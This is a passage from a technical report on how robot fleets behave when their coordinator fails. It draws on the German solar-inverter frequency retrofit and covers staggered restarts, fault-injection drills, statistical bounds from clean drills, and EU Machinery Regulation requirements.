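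The rule was meant to protect repair workers. If a fault cuts a street off from the main grid, solar panels can keep its cables live. An unusual frequency is one sign of such a cut. Disconnecting a few small generators did no harm to the rest of the grid, and it helped slightly when the frequency was high.

By 2011, however, about 315,000 of the systems FNN considered for conversion, with a combined capacity of about 9 gigawatts (GW), had the old rule. The frequency is practically the same from Portugal to Poland, so every inverter could receive the trigger at almost the same moment without communication. The grid's reserve power was limited. The continental grid is designed to withstand a sudden imbalance of 3 GW, according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators.

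ENTSO-E simulated what could happen on a sunny day with low demand:

1. The frequency is already slightly high, at 50.1 Hz.
2. A fault disconnects 2 GW of consumption, for instance an export cable to Britain. The frequency rises to 50.2 Hz.
3. Solar and other small generators supplying about 6.3 GW disconnect. The surplus becomes a shortage, and the frequency falls.
4. Between 49.8 and 49.6 Hz, generators supplying another 0.7 GW reach their lower limits and disconnect.
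5. At 49.5 Hz, more than 5 GW follows.
6. At 49 Hz, the grid starts cutting off customers to prevent a collapse.

In the simulation, the grid started with a surplus of power but ended with a shortage that forced it to cut off customers, even assuming that Germany and Italy had finished converting their inverters. ENTSO-E warned that until those conversions were finished, the first round of cutting off customers might not stop the collapse. It calculated that at most 4.5 GW of generation could safely disconnect at 50.2 Hz across the whole area.

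Germany ordered the conversion in July 2012. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012) ranks the options for low-voltage inverters. If possible, an inverter should reduce its output gradually as the frequency rises. If that would require replacing the inverter, it should instead disconnect at one of 16 thresholds between 50.25 and 51.00 Hz. If even that would require a replacement, the owner can leave the inverter as it is.

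Grid operators had to spread the thresholds evenly over the affected capacity, not the number of inverters. If inverters supplying 6 GW are split equally among the 16 thresholds, each step disconnects 375 MW, about an eighth of the imbalance the grid can withstand. An inverter also has to wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, so that it doesn't switch on and off repeatedly.

The conversion was slow because technicians had to visit most sites. FNN had estimated that it would take three years and cost 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 560 euros per system. *System Stability Regulation*, an online notice for German grid operators, reports that 14,330 systems with 193,717 inverters had been converted by the end of September 2013. According to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014), the legal deadlines ran until the end of 2014,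 but the work was delayed because it involved grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers.

Germany had finished converting the 50.2 Hz systems by the end of 2018. *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018) reports that the programme covered about 500,000 systems totalling 14.5 GW. It estimates that the remaining German systems could supply between 2.65 and 3.35 GW, close to Germany's target of 3.16 GW.

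Their study for the German economics ministry also suggests that ENTSO-E's scenario was pessimistic. ENTSO-E combined low demand with strong sunshine, but demand is usually lowest at night. Döring and colleagues simulated every hour of a year. With the systems still unconverted at the end of 2017, losing 2 GW of consumption when the frequency started at 50.1 Hz pushed it past 50.2 Hz in almost 400 hours, all at night. At most 0.65 GW disconnected in those hours, and the grid remained stable every time. This result does not show that the original 9 GW was harmless, and a larger fault on a sunny day could still be dangerous.

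Low frequencies were a bigger remaining risk. In the same study, losing a 3 GW power station when the frequency was 49.9 Hz led to a frequency below 49 Hz in 341 hours of the year. Other plants shared a threshold at 49.5 Hz, and *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the economics ministry (BMWi), describes a second conversion programme for about 21,000 of them. Anyone who corrects one shared threshold in a fleet should look for the next one that a spreading failure would reach.

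It is also unclear how well the staggered thresholds work. Döring and colleagues note that nobody had specified how quickly each converted inverter must disconnect, and that the effect on the whole grid was unknown. The staggering removes the single large step, but the inverters' different delays could still bunch some of the smaller steps.

If a fleet's operator can change the fallback rule's time-outs and thresholds remotely, nobody has to visit every robot to correct the rule after delivery. But the update channel then becomes a shared cause of failure, because one wrong value can reach every robot.

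### Why robots still need common rules

Robots should still share some fallback rules, because two robots can avoid a collision without communicating only if each can predict what the other will do.

Suppose a truck heading north meets one heading west at a blind crossing. The northbound truck waits if the rule is "give way to the right", and the westbound truck waits if it is "give way to the left". Either rule works if both trucks follow it. But if each truck has one of the two rules at random, there is a 25% chance that both drive on and a 25% chance that both wait.

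The collision-avoidance method ORCA divides each swerve between two robots, so it relies on both following the same rule. One-way aisles work only if every truck has stored the same direction for each aisle. A shared rule can still treat robots differently, for example by letting the lower-numbered robot go first, as long as both robots know both numbers.

This suggests a principle for designing a fleet's fallback behaviour: keep right-of-way rules identical, and vary timing, destinations and demands on shared resources.

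The principle fits the San Francisco blackout. Treating dark signals as four-way stops kept the cars predictable, but their shared need for remote staff caused the queue. The principle also fits the 30 drones returning to one pad, which need different heights and landing times but the same rule about who gives way. Baidu's stoppage in Wuhan is a weak test of it because the cause is still undisclosed.

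Fallback thresholds don't always need to vary. Germany's preferred solution gave many inverters the same response curve, which works because the response is gradual. With the curve that Döring and colleagues assume, an inverter reduces its output by 4% at 50.3 Hz instead of switching off completely at 50.2 Hz. Similarly, every robot in a fleet can slow down after the same number of missed heartbeats, as long as slowing down doesn't use up a shared resource. Different thresholds matter most for abrupt actions, such as stopping in a lane or setting off for a bay.

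Varying how robots fall back reduces how many compete for the same thing, but it cannot correct a fallback that is unsafe for every robot, such as hovering in the strong wind at the Melbourne show.

### Random delays and assigned bays

The simplest way to vary timing is for each robot to wait a random time before it moves, much as Raft's random timers keep all members from starting an election together. The range of delays has to suit the resource's capacity. If 200 trucks start at random moments over 20 minutes, an average of 10 a minute enter the main aisle, which is its capacity, but more than 10 would arrive in about four minutes out of ten. Spreading the starts over 40 minutes reduces that to about one minute in 80.

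Random delays make clearing the aisle take longer, and trucks stand wherever they stopped in the meantime. Fixed starting times would clear the same aisle in 20 minutes with no surges, but they require a list that covers every truck and a common starting signal, which random delays do not. Random delays suit actions that can safely wait, so a truck should never delay braking for a person or leaving the strip in front of a fire exit.

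Random choices work less well for destinations. If 200 trucks each pick one of 200 bays at random, about 73 bays stay empty and 73 trucks find theirs taken. Those trucks then search for another bay without a coordinator, which creates more traffic.

Assigning each truck its own bay in advance avoids this. The fleet then needs 200 bays, which at 1.5 square metres each take up 300 square metres that could hold stock. A truck far from its permanent bay can also have to cross the main aisle to reach it. The coordinator can shorten the trip by including a nearby bay in every new order, so that each truck still has its latest assignment after the coordinator fails. The coordinator must not assign the same bay to another truck until it has confirmed that the first truck has received a new one.

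### Different software in different robots

If all 200 robot trucks in a fleet run the same program, one programming error can stop them all. If half of them instead run a program from a second supplier, an error stops 100 trucks, but the fleet now has two programs that can contain errors. If both are equally reliable, the average number of trucks stopped per year stays the same.

The fleet still benefits, because total waiting time grows faster than the number of trucks stopped. When 200 trucks ask for help at once, they wait a total of 4,100 robot-minutes. When they ask in two separate groups of 100, each group waits 1,050 robot-minutes, for a total of 2,100.

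Halving the waiting time this way is expensive, because the operator has to buy, test and update two programs and check how trucks running different programs behave when they meet. Both suppliers may also misread the same unclear specification. And separate programs don't prevent failures in a shared network or power supply.

Staggered updates provide some of the same protection at a lower cost. The operator can install a new version on 10 trucks, wait a week and then continue. An error that appears within that week stops only those 10 trucks. One that appears only during a coordinator outage would probably go unnoticed, so the operator should simulate an outage for those trucks before continuing. The fleet runs two versions during the rollout, so an update that changes right-of-way rules needs a different procedure, such as updating all the trucks while they are parked.

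### Limits on help requests

A help desk can accept only 10 requests at a time and reject the rest immediately, so that no accepted request waits more than about 2 minutes. A rejected truck then follows its second rule, such as turning away from the junction and parking. The truck also needs a time limit that triggers the same rule if it gets no reply, because the link to the help desk may have failed too.

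With this limit, some trucks that need help won't get it quickly, so the desk should rank requests by how much harm a delay would do and keep a separate line for emergencies. It should help a truck blocking a fire exit before one in a quiet aisle that asked three seconds earlier.

Operators can also answer several robots at once. If 20 trucks are waiting at a junction with a failed warning light, one person can check the junction by camera and clear them to cross in turn, which takes one minute of work instead of 20. But a wrong answer then affects all 20 trucks, so the approval should expire after a few minutes and each truck should still check the crossing with its own sensors.

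### Staged restart

Releasing robots in small batches after an outage prevents a traffic surge but takes time. If 10 of the 200 trucks restart each minute, the last group begins after 19 minutes. The trucks wait about 32 robot-hours in total, but the main aisle stays within its capacity. Before releasing each group, the coordinator should confirm that the previous one is moving normally, so that it doesn't keep sending trucks into a new jam.

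ENTSO-E recommends a similar procedure for generators. A small or medium-sized plant may reconnect automatically once the frequency has stayed between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz for 60 to 300 seconds. It may then increase its output by at most 20% of its maximum each minute, so it needs at least five minutes to reach full power. The largest plants are not allowed to reconnect automatically.

A staged restart also has to deal with any overload left over from the outage. If the help desk is stuck in a metastable failure, restarted trucks that send requests at their normal rate will keep it there. The operators first have to remove duplicate requests or hold back new ones until the backlog is gone.

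### Cool-down periods

A fleet can also respond to one robot's failure by making the others more cautious for a while. *Failure-Aware Multi-Robot Coordination for Resilient and Adaptive Target Tracking* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to drones that follow moving ground robots. Unknown danger zones can disrupt the drones' sensors or radio links. When a drone fails temporarily, the planner switches the whole team to extremely cautious settings for 10 time steps (one second in the simulations) to prevent further failures and a cascade.

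After that, the team's caution depends on how many drones are still affected. If one of three is affected, the settings move a third of the way from the riskiest to the safest. Drones that can communicate also share what they learn about the danger zone. A drone that has permanently lost its radio circles the zone's estimated centre to show its teammates where the danger is.

In simulations with three drones and three targets, averaged over ten runs, the adaptive team kept tracking its targets after temporary failures, while a team that did not respond to failures lost track of them. Li and colleagues also demonstrated the method with small real drones. They did not test the cool-down on its own, so the improvement may have come mainly from avoiding known danger zones.

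Another comparison gives some support to caution in general. In a longer simulation with three danger zones, a team with risky settings failed soon after reaching the first zone, and one with medium settings failed after about 400 of the 600 steps. Only the cautious team reached the end. The drones flew at different heights and the planner ignored collisions between them, so the results don't show whether robots that suddenly became cautious would jam an aisle.

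A cool-down is a correlated fallback, because one robot's problem changes the behaviour of the whole team. This is manageable with three drones but scales badly. On the warehouse network with clustered losses, the fleet would have 43,200 slowdowns a day, or one every 2 seconds on average. If these came at random moments and each started a one-second cool-down for all 200 trucks, the fleet would spend about 40% of its time in cool-down. With a ten-second cool-down, it would spend over 99%. A large fleet should therefore limit the cool-down to robots near the failure and start it only after a more serious event, such as a robot that has stopped and lost contact.

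### Closing a zone instead of stopping the fleet

Ogorelysheva and colleagues also simulated how much more work a fleet gets done when it closes off a small dead zone around a hazard instead of stopping altogether. They used a 50-by-50 grid and ran each setting 30 times, for 1,000 time steps each. A hazard appeared at a random moment, on average about a quarter of the way through.

The table gives approximate results for a fleet of 15 robots. Robots that go around the zone must always keep a minimum distance from each other, and the table shows three such distances for a one-cell zone.

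| Response to the hazard | Jobs finished, one-cell zone | Jobs finished, nine-cell zone |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet stops | 50 | 50 |
| Robots whose routes cross the zone drive in and stay there | 210 | 210 |
| They go around, keeping 17 cells apart (proven safe) | 74 | 38 |
| They go around, keeping 9 cells apart | 120 | 75 |
| They go around, keeping 4 cells apart | 160 | 125 |

Letting robots drive into the zone preserves most of the work but typically loses one or two robots. Going around saves every robot except one already inside, but to guarantee that no robots collide, they must stay 17 cells apart for a one-cell zone and 33 for a nine-cell zone. Only about five of the 15 robots could then move on the floor at once, or two to three with the larger zone. The robots must keep this spacing all day, even if no hazard ever appears.

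Smaller distances let the robots do more work but have not been proven safe. The robots did not collide in any run at 9 cells, but at 4 cells they collided in one of the 30 runs with 25 robots.

The comparison understates how well a full stop can perform, because the simulated fleet never restarts. A working fleet of 15 would finish about 225 jobs in the 1,000 steps, so each step of a full stop loses roughly 0.23 jobs. By this estimate, a full stop loses less work than letting robots drive into the zone if it ends within about 40 steps, and less than always keeping the proven-safe distance for a one-cell zone if it ends within about 650. Closing a zone therefore makes most sense when a hazard will last for hours, such as a chemical spill. If staff can remove a fallen box in a minute, a brief stop may lose less work.

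However, Ogorelysheva and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a full stop can cause secondary collisions. They also acknowledge that their simulation assumes planning takes no time and all robots move at the same speed, and that it includes only one zone and no people. Tests on larger grids with up to 100 robots showed no new trends.

Closing a zone contains a local hazard, but it normally depends on the coordinator to announce the closure and plan new routes around it. To keep this protection during an outage, the operator could divide the warehouse in advance into four areas, each with its own controller, network equipment and power supply. If one controller fails, about 50 trucks fall back instead of 200, and the other controllers stop sending trucks into that area. But small stoppages become more frequent because there are four controllers that can fail, and trucks have to wait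 at the borders until the next area accepts them.

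## Testing a fleet's behaviour without its coordinator

A warehouse divided into four areas should lose only about 50 trucks when one area's controller fails. The operator can check this by switching one off and counting the trucks that stop. If 120 stop, the areas share something that nobody had listed, such as a network switch or a login server.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Implementing Communications Impairments on A-UGV Systems* (2021) describes how to run such a test on one driverless vehicle. The tester first disturbs the connection while the vehicle is switched on but standing still, in case it reacts dangerously. The vehicle then does its task once with a good connection and once with a disturbed one. The tester writes down the expected behaviour beforehand, for example "stops and resumes without help", and the vehicle fails if it does anything else.

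The practice covers interruptions, lost messages, low data rates and delays. It recommends creating them with software on a wired part of the network, because radio interference is hard to repeat exactly. This method leaves the truck's radio connected to its access point, so the tester should also switch off the access points in some runs. During an interruption, a network may discard messages or store them and deliver them late. The tester should try both, because a truck could act on an old order when the link returns.

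*RoboFACTS* (2026), a framework for trials with several robots, sets the predicted outcomes and the analysis plan before the main runs and logs every deviation. It also injects faults that the robots' software does not report. Fleet tests need to include such faults because a coordinator may keep sending heartbeats after its planner has frozen.

### Seven tests, from one truck to the whole fleet

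| Test | What to inject | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One truck cut off | Block all its messages: once in a storage aisle, once at a junction, once in the fire-exit strip | It stops in a forbidden place, or the coordinator gives its reserved route to another truck |
| 2. One zone cut off | Switch off the radio access points in one area | Trucks from outside keep entering, or the queue at the border blocks a junction |
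| 3. A split into two groups | Block messages between 80 trucks and the other 120, then block them in one direction only | Both groups send a truck to the same lift or start the same job |
| 4. Total loss | Stop the coordinator's server; in a second run, switch off the wireless network too | The fleet misses any of the pass marks below |
| 5. Flickering link | Cut the link for 4, 6, 29 and 31 seconds at a time | Trucks repeatedly set off and turn back, or act on late orders |
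| 6. Wrong orders from a live coordinator | Send two trucks overlapping routes, and send one truck to park in the fire-exit strip | Trucks collide, or a truck parks where its stored map forbids it |
| 7. The coordinator's return | Restart the server with records ten minutes old, after staff have pushed three trucks aside | A truck moves before the coordinator has confirmed its position, or obeys an order from before the outage |

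The fifth test uses times just below and just above the limits in the staged response, in which trucks stop after five missed heartbeats and leave for their bays after 30 seconds. If the link returns after 31 seconds, the trucks have just set off.

The sixth test needs empty trucks and a closed area, because only the trucks' scanners and stored rules can prevent a collision. Giacomossi and colleagues treat the same fault as hazardous in their drone design, because if one drone broadcasts a corrupted flight path and nothing checks it, others may fly into that drone.

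Published work gives less guidance on the seventh test. Ogorelysheva and colleagues left the return of isolated robots to future work. In *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), exploration robots that have been out of contact drive to a spot with strong reception to send their stored data. If a robot's backlog has not shrunk after 60 seconds, possibly because the network is congested, the robot moves closer to the base station. This can help a single robot, but 200 trucks with the same rule could all head for the same place. The seventh test should therefore start with every truck holding ten minutes of unsent reports.

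### Pass marks for a total loss

A fleet can perform poorly even when each truck does well in tests. If each truck has a 99.5% chance of behaving correctly, and failures are independent, all 200 trucks will behave correctly in only 37% of drills. *AERoS* (2023), a method for showing that robot swarms are safe, therefore includes measures for the whole group, such as the share of robots standing still outside the delivery site and the time since any robot last moved.

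Suppose the coordinator's server stops while all 200 trucks in the invented warehouse are working at full load. A truck in a junction or the exit strip has to drive at most 5 metres to get clear. Sixty trucks have to use the main aisle and then drive up to 60 metres at 0.5 m/s to reach their bays.

| Measure | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time until every truck stands clear of junctions and the exit strip | 20 seconds | A truck that starts clearing 5 metres at the fifth missed heartbeat stops after about 16 seconds |
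| Time until every truck is in its bay | 10 minutes | Waiting 30 seconds, entering the aisle at 10 trucks a minute and driving 60 metres takes about 8.5 minutes |
| Trucks stopped in a junction or the exit strip after the first 20 seconds | None | One truck can narrow an escape route or start a queue |
| Closest approach between two trucks | 0.3 metres | If tracking can be wrong by 0.1 metres per truck, a measured gap of 0.2 metres could be a collision |
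| Most trucks entering the main aisle in one minute | 10 | This is the aisle's capacity |
| Most help requests waiting at once | 10 | Five operators can clear them in 2 minutes |
| Time from the server's return to normal output | 30 minutes | A restart in groups of ten takes 19 minutes, which leaves 11 for checks and delays |

All seven marks apply to the worst moment or the slowest truck. If 199 trucks park within nine minutes and one stops in front of the fire exit, the fleet fails, even though its average looks excellent. The fleet meets the last mark only if output then stays normal for at least another 15 minutes, because a backlog of requests can make output drop again.

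Testers should track the trucks' positions with cameras or trackers that do not rely on the trucks' navigation, because a truck with a wrong map could report that it is in its bay while standing in the exit strip. People should stay off the floor during early drills, and testers can use dummies to check that the trucks still stop for people.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose each drill has the same chance p of failing, and the drills are independent. The chance of n clean drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

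(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 drills without a failure, the operator can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. After ten drills without a failure, the bound is about 26%. One failure in 300 drills raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

At one drill a week, 300 drills take almost six years. The fleet's software will change in that time, so clean drills on older versions will be weaker evidence about the current one.

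Testing alone cannot confirm very low failure rates. Giacomossi and colleagues set a target of fewer than one collision involving several drones per billion flight hours. Showing that a fleet meets this target by the same rule would take 3 billion hours without such a collision, or more than 11,000 years with 30 drones flying day and night. A designer has to support such a target with analysis and tests of the individual parts.

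A drill with 200 trucks counts as only one trial of anything the trucks share. After one clean drill, the correct bound for a shared fault is therefore 95%. Counting the drill as 200 trials would wrongly give 1.5%.

Faults in a real fleet can be far from independent. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) logged 96 robots practising a handling task for a day. The log contains 30 faults on 22 robots, and 19 of the faults began with a computing or network problem. Some affected several robots at once. For example, when a host computer ran out of memory, four neighbouring robots stopped within two minutes. If faults were independent and occurred at the day's average rate, the chance of those four robots failing in any given two-minute period would be about one in 190 billion.

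The rest of the fleet kept working. In the ten minutes after a typical fault, it completed 99% as many task attempts as in the ten minutes before, and the figure never fell below 88% after any fault. Based on a replay of the records, stopping all robots for five minutes after each fault would have preserved only an estimated 86% of the day's work. These results support restarting only the affected robots. However, the robots worked at their own stations, so a stopped one did not block the others as a truck in an aisle would.

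### Deliberate faults on real robots

*Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) tested drones and small wheeled robots that form a hierarchy under one leader. The researchers shut robots down by remote command, which made drones land where they were. When the leader failed, another robot automatically replaced it.

In five further trials, the researchers shut down arbitrary robots without replacing them while the group moved through a narrowing passage. When wheeled robots failed, the remaining robots stayed connected and finished. When a drone failed, some of the wheeled robots below it in the hierarchy lost contact with the group, but the rest continued. The group reorganised itself in every trial where at least one drone and one wheeled robot still worked.

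This is useful evidence that a group of real robots can replace its leader, but five trials without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%. The researchers tested a loss of all communication only in simulation, with 65 robots and 50 trials each for outages of 0.5, 1 and 30 seconds. The group recovered every time and left at most three robots behind. Leaving three robots behind may be acceptable in a search, but in the invented warehouse the fleet could fail the drill if those robots stood in a junction.

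### What simulation can miss

A simulator can run thousands of outages overnight, including ones that would be too dangerous to stage on a real floor. It can also vary the fleet's size and place trucks in unlucky positions that a few real drills would probably never produce.

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* trains and tests its robots on the same floor plan and at the same rates of communication loss, but with new starting points and goals in the tests. This checks whether the robots can handle new traffic, but not whether they can handle an unexpected loss rate or blocked aisle.

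Real robots also vary more than simulated ones. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) measured speed differences of up to 0.6 m/s between the fastest and slowest boats, compared with 0.1 m/s in simulation. Over ten seconds, that could create a gap of 6 metres instead of 1. The swarm still worked, but a warehouse test that relied on precise spacing might not work.

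Common-cause failures are especially easy to miss if the simulator and the fleet share a mistake. Suppose the trucks' stored map shows the fire-exit strip 3 metres from its real position, and the simulator loads the same map. The trucks could avoid the simulated strip in 10,000 outages and park in the real one every time. The 3/n rule would give a bound of 0.03%, but that bound would hold only for a building that matches the map.

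The operator can reduce this risk by having someone survey the floor without using the fleet's map, and by feeding recorded radio gaps into the simulator. If radio losses cluster on the real network, a simulator that treats them as independent would predict far too few false alarms. The operator should also simulate a few outages before drilling the same ones on the real floor, and investigate any large difference between the simulated and real results.

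### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers warehouse trucks and industrial humanoids. It largely leaves aircraft, road vehicles, ships and military machines to other rules. It becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023).

Under the regulation, a network connection that is interrupted, returns or fluctuates must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must not start unexpectedly or drop anything it holds, and it must still be able to stop. The first, fifth and seventh tests check these points directly. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after a stop only if this creates no hazard.

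For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation adds three main requirements:

- The machine's own control system must perform the safety functions, even when a remote supervisor gives an order.
- The machine must work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the risk assessment.
- Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to receive information remotely and to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position.

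If this supervisory function is not active, the machine "shall not be able to operate". It is unclear whether a truck that loses its network in front of a fire exit must stop there, because the supervisor can no longer reach it, or may first make a preset move clear of the exit. The ban on hazardous situations after a network failure favours allowing the move, because blocking the exit would itself be a hazard.

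Official guidance has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission had released four chapters of its own guide by November 2026, but that the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) states that the Commission's guide will not be binding. In April, the Commission was still preparing its first list of harmonised standards under the regulation, the standards that manufacturers use to show that they comply.

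### Who answers for the fleet

The regulation's definition of machinery includes groups of machines arranged and controlled to "function as an integral whole". A fleet under one coordinator might fit this definition, and someone would then have to assess its risks as a whole. Stop controls on machines designed to work together must also be able to stop related equipment if its continued operation would be dangerous.

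The company that uses a fleet may count as its manufacturer, because the regulation includes companies that build machinery for their own use. HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment, advises that adding a new type of machine requires at least a new risk analysis. If the analysis finds new or greater hazards for the overall system, the user becomes the system's manufacturer. A warehouse that combines trucks from three makers under its own coordinator could therefore become a manufacturer without intending to.

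Even then, these provisions set no pass criteria for the fleet as a whole, such as a limit on how many trucks may stop at once. Current standards and the draft ISO 25785-1, for robots that can fall, mainly cover single machines.

| Rule or standard | What it covers | What the fleet's operator still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | No hazard when the network fails or returns | How many trucks may stop together, and where |
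| ISO 3691-4 | Braking, detecting people and an emergency stop on each truck | Whether one truck's emergency stop should halt the others |
| VDA 5050, which is not a safety standard | Messages between robots and the coordinator | How the coordinator prevents overlapping routes |
| ASTM's practice for disturbed communications | Repeatable tests around one vehicle's task | Which faults to inject across the fleet, and the pass marks |

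ASTM's *Subcommittee F45.04 on System Communication and Interoperability* lists that practice as its only active standard. One of its two proposed standards concerns interference in wireless systems.

### Questions for a fleet operator

An assessor can ask for these answers before visiting the site, and then choose two or three to check with a live drill:

1. What does each type of robot do when the coordinator goes silent, and after how many seconds?
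2. Which servers, network parts, power supplies, maps and software do the robots share, and how many robots stop if each of these fails?
3. Where must a robot never stop, and who has checked those places on the real floor?
4. When did you last switch off the coordinator under full load, what result did you predict, and what happened?
5. How long did the slowest robot take to reach a safe state, and how close did any two robots come?
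6. What does a robot do if it asks for help and nobody answers?
7. What prevents two groups that have lost contact from using the same lift or doing the same job?
8. How does a robot recognise an order from before the outage, and who authorises the restart?
9. Which data and software does your simulator share with the fleet, and how well did it predict your last real drill?
10. What has changed since that drill, and which tests have you repeated?
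11. Which company is legally the manufacturer of the combined system, and where is its risk assessment?
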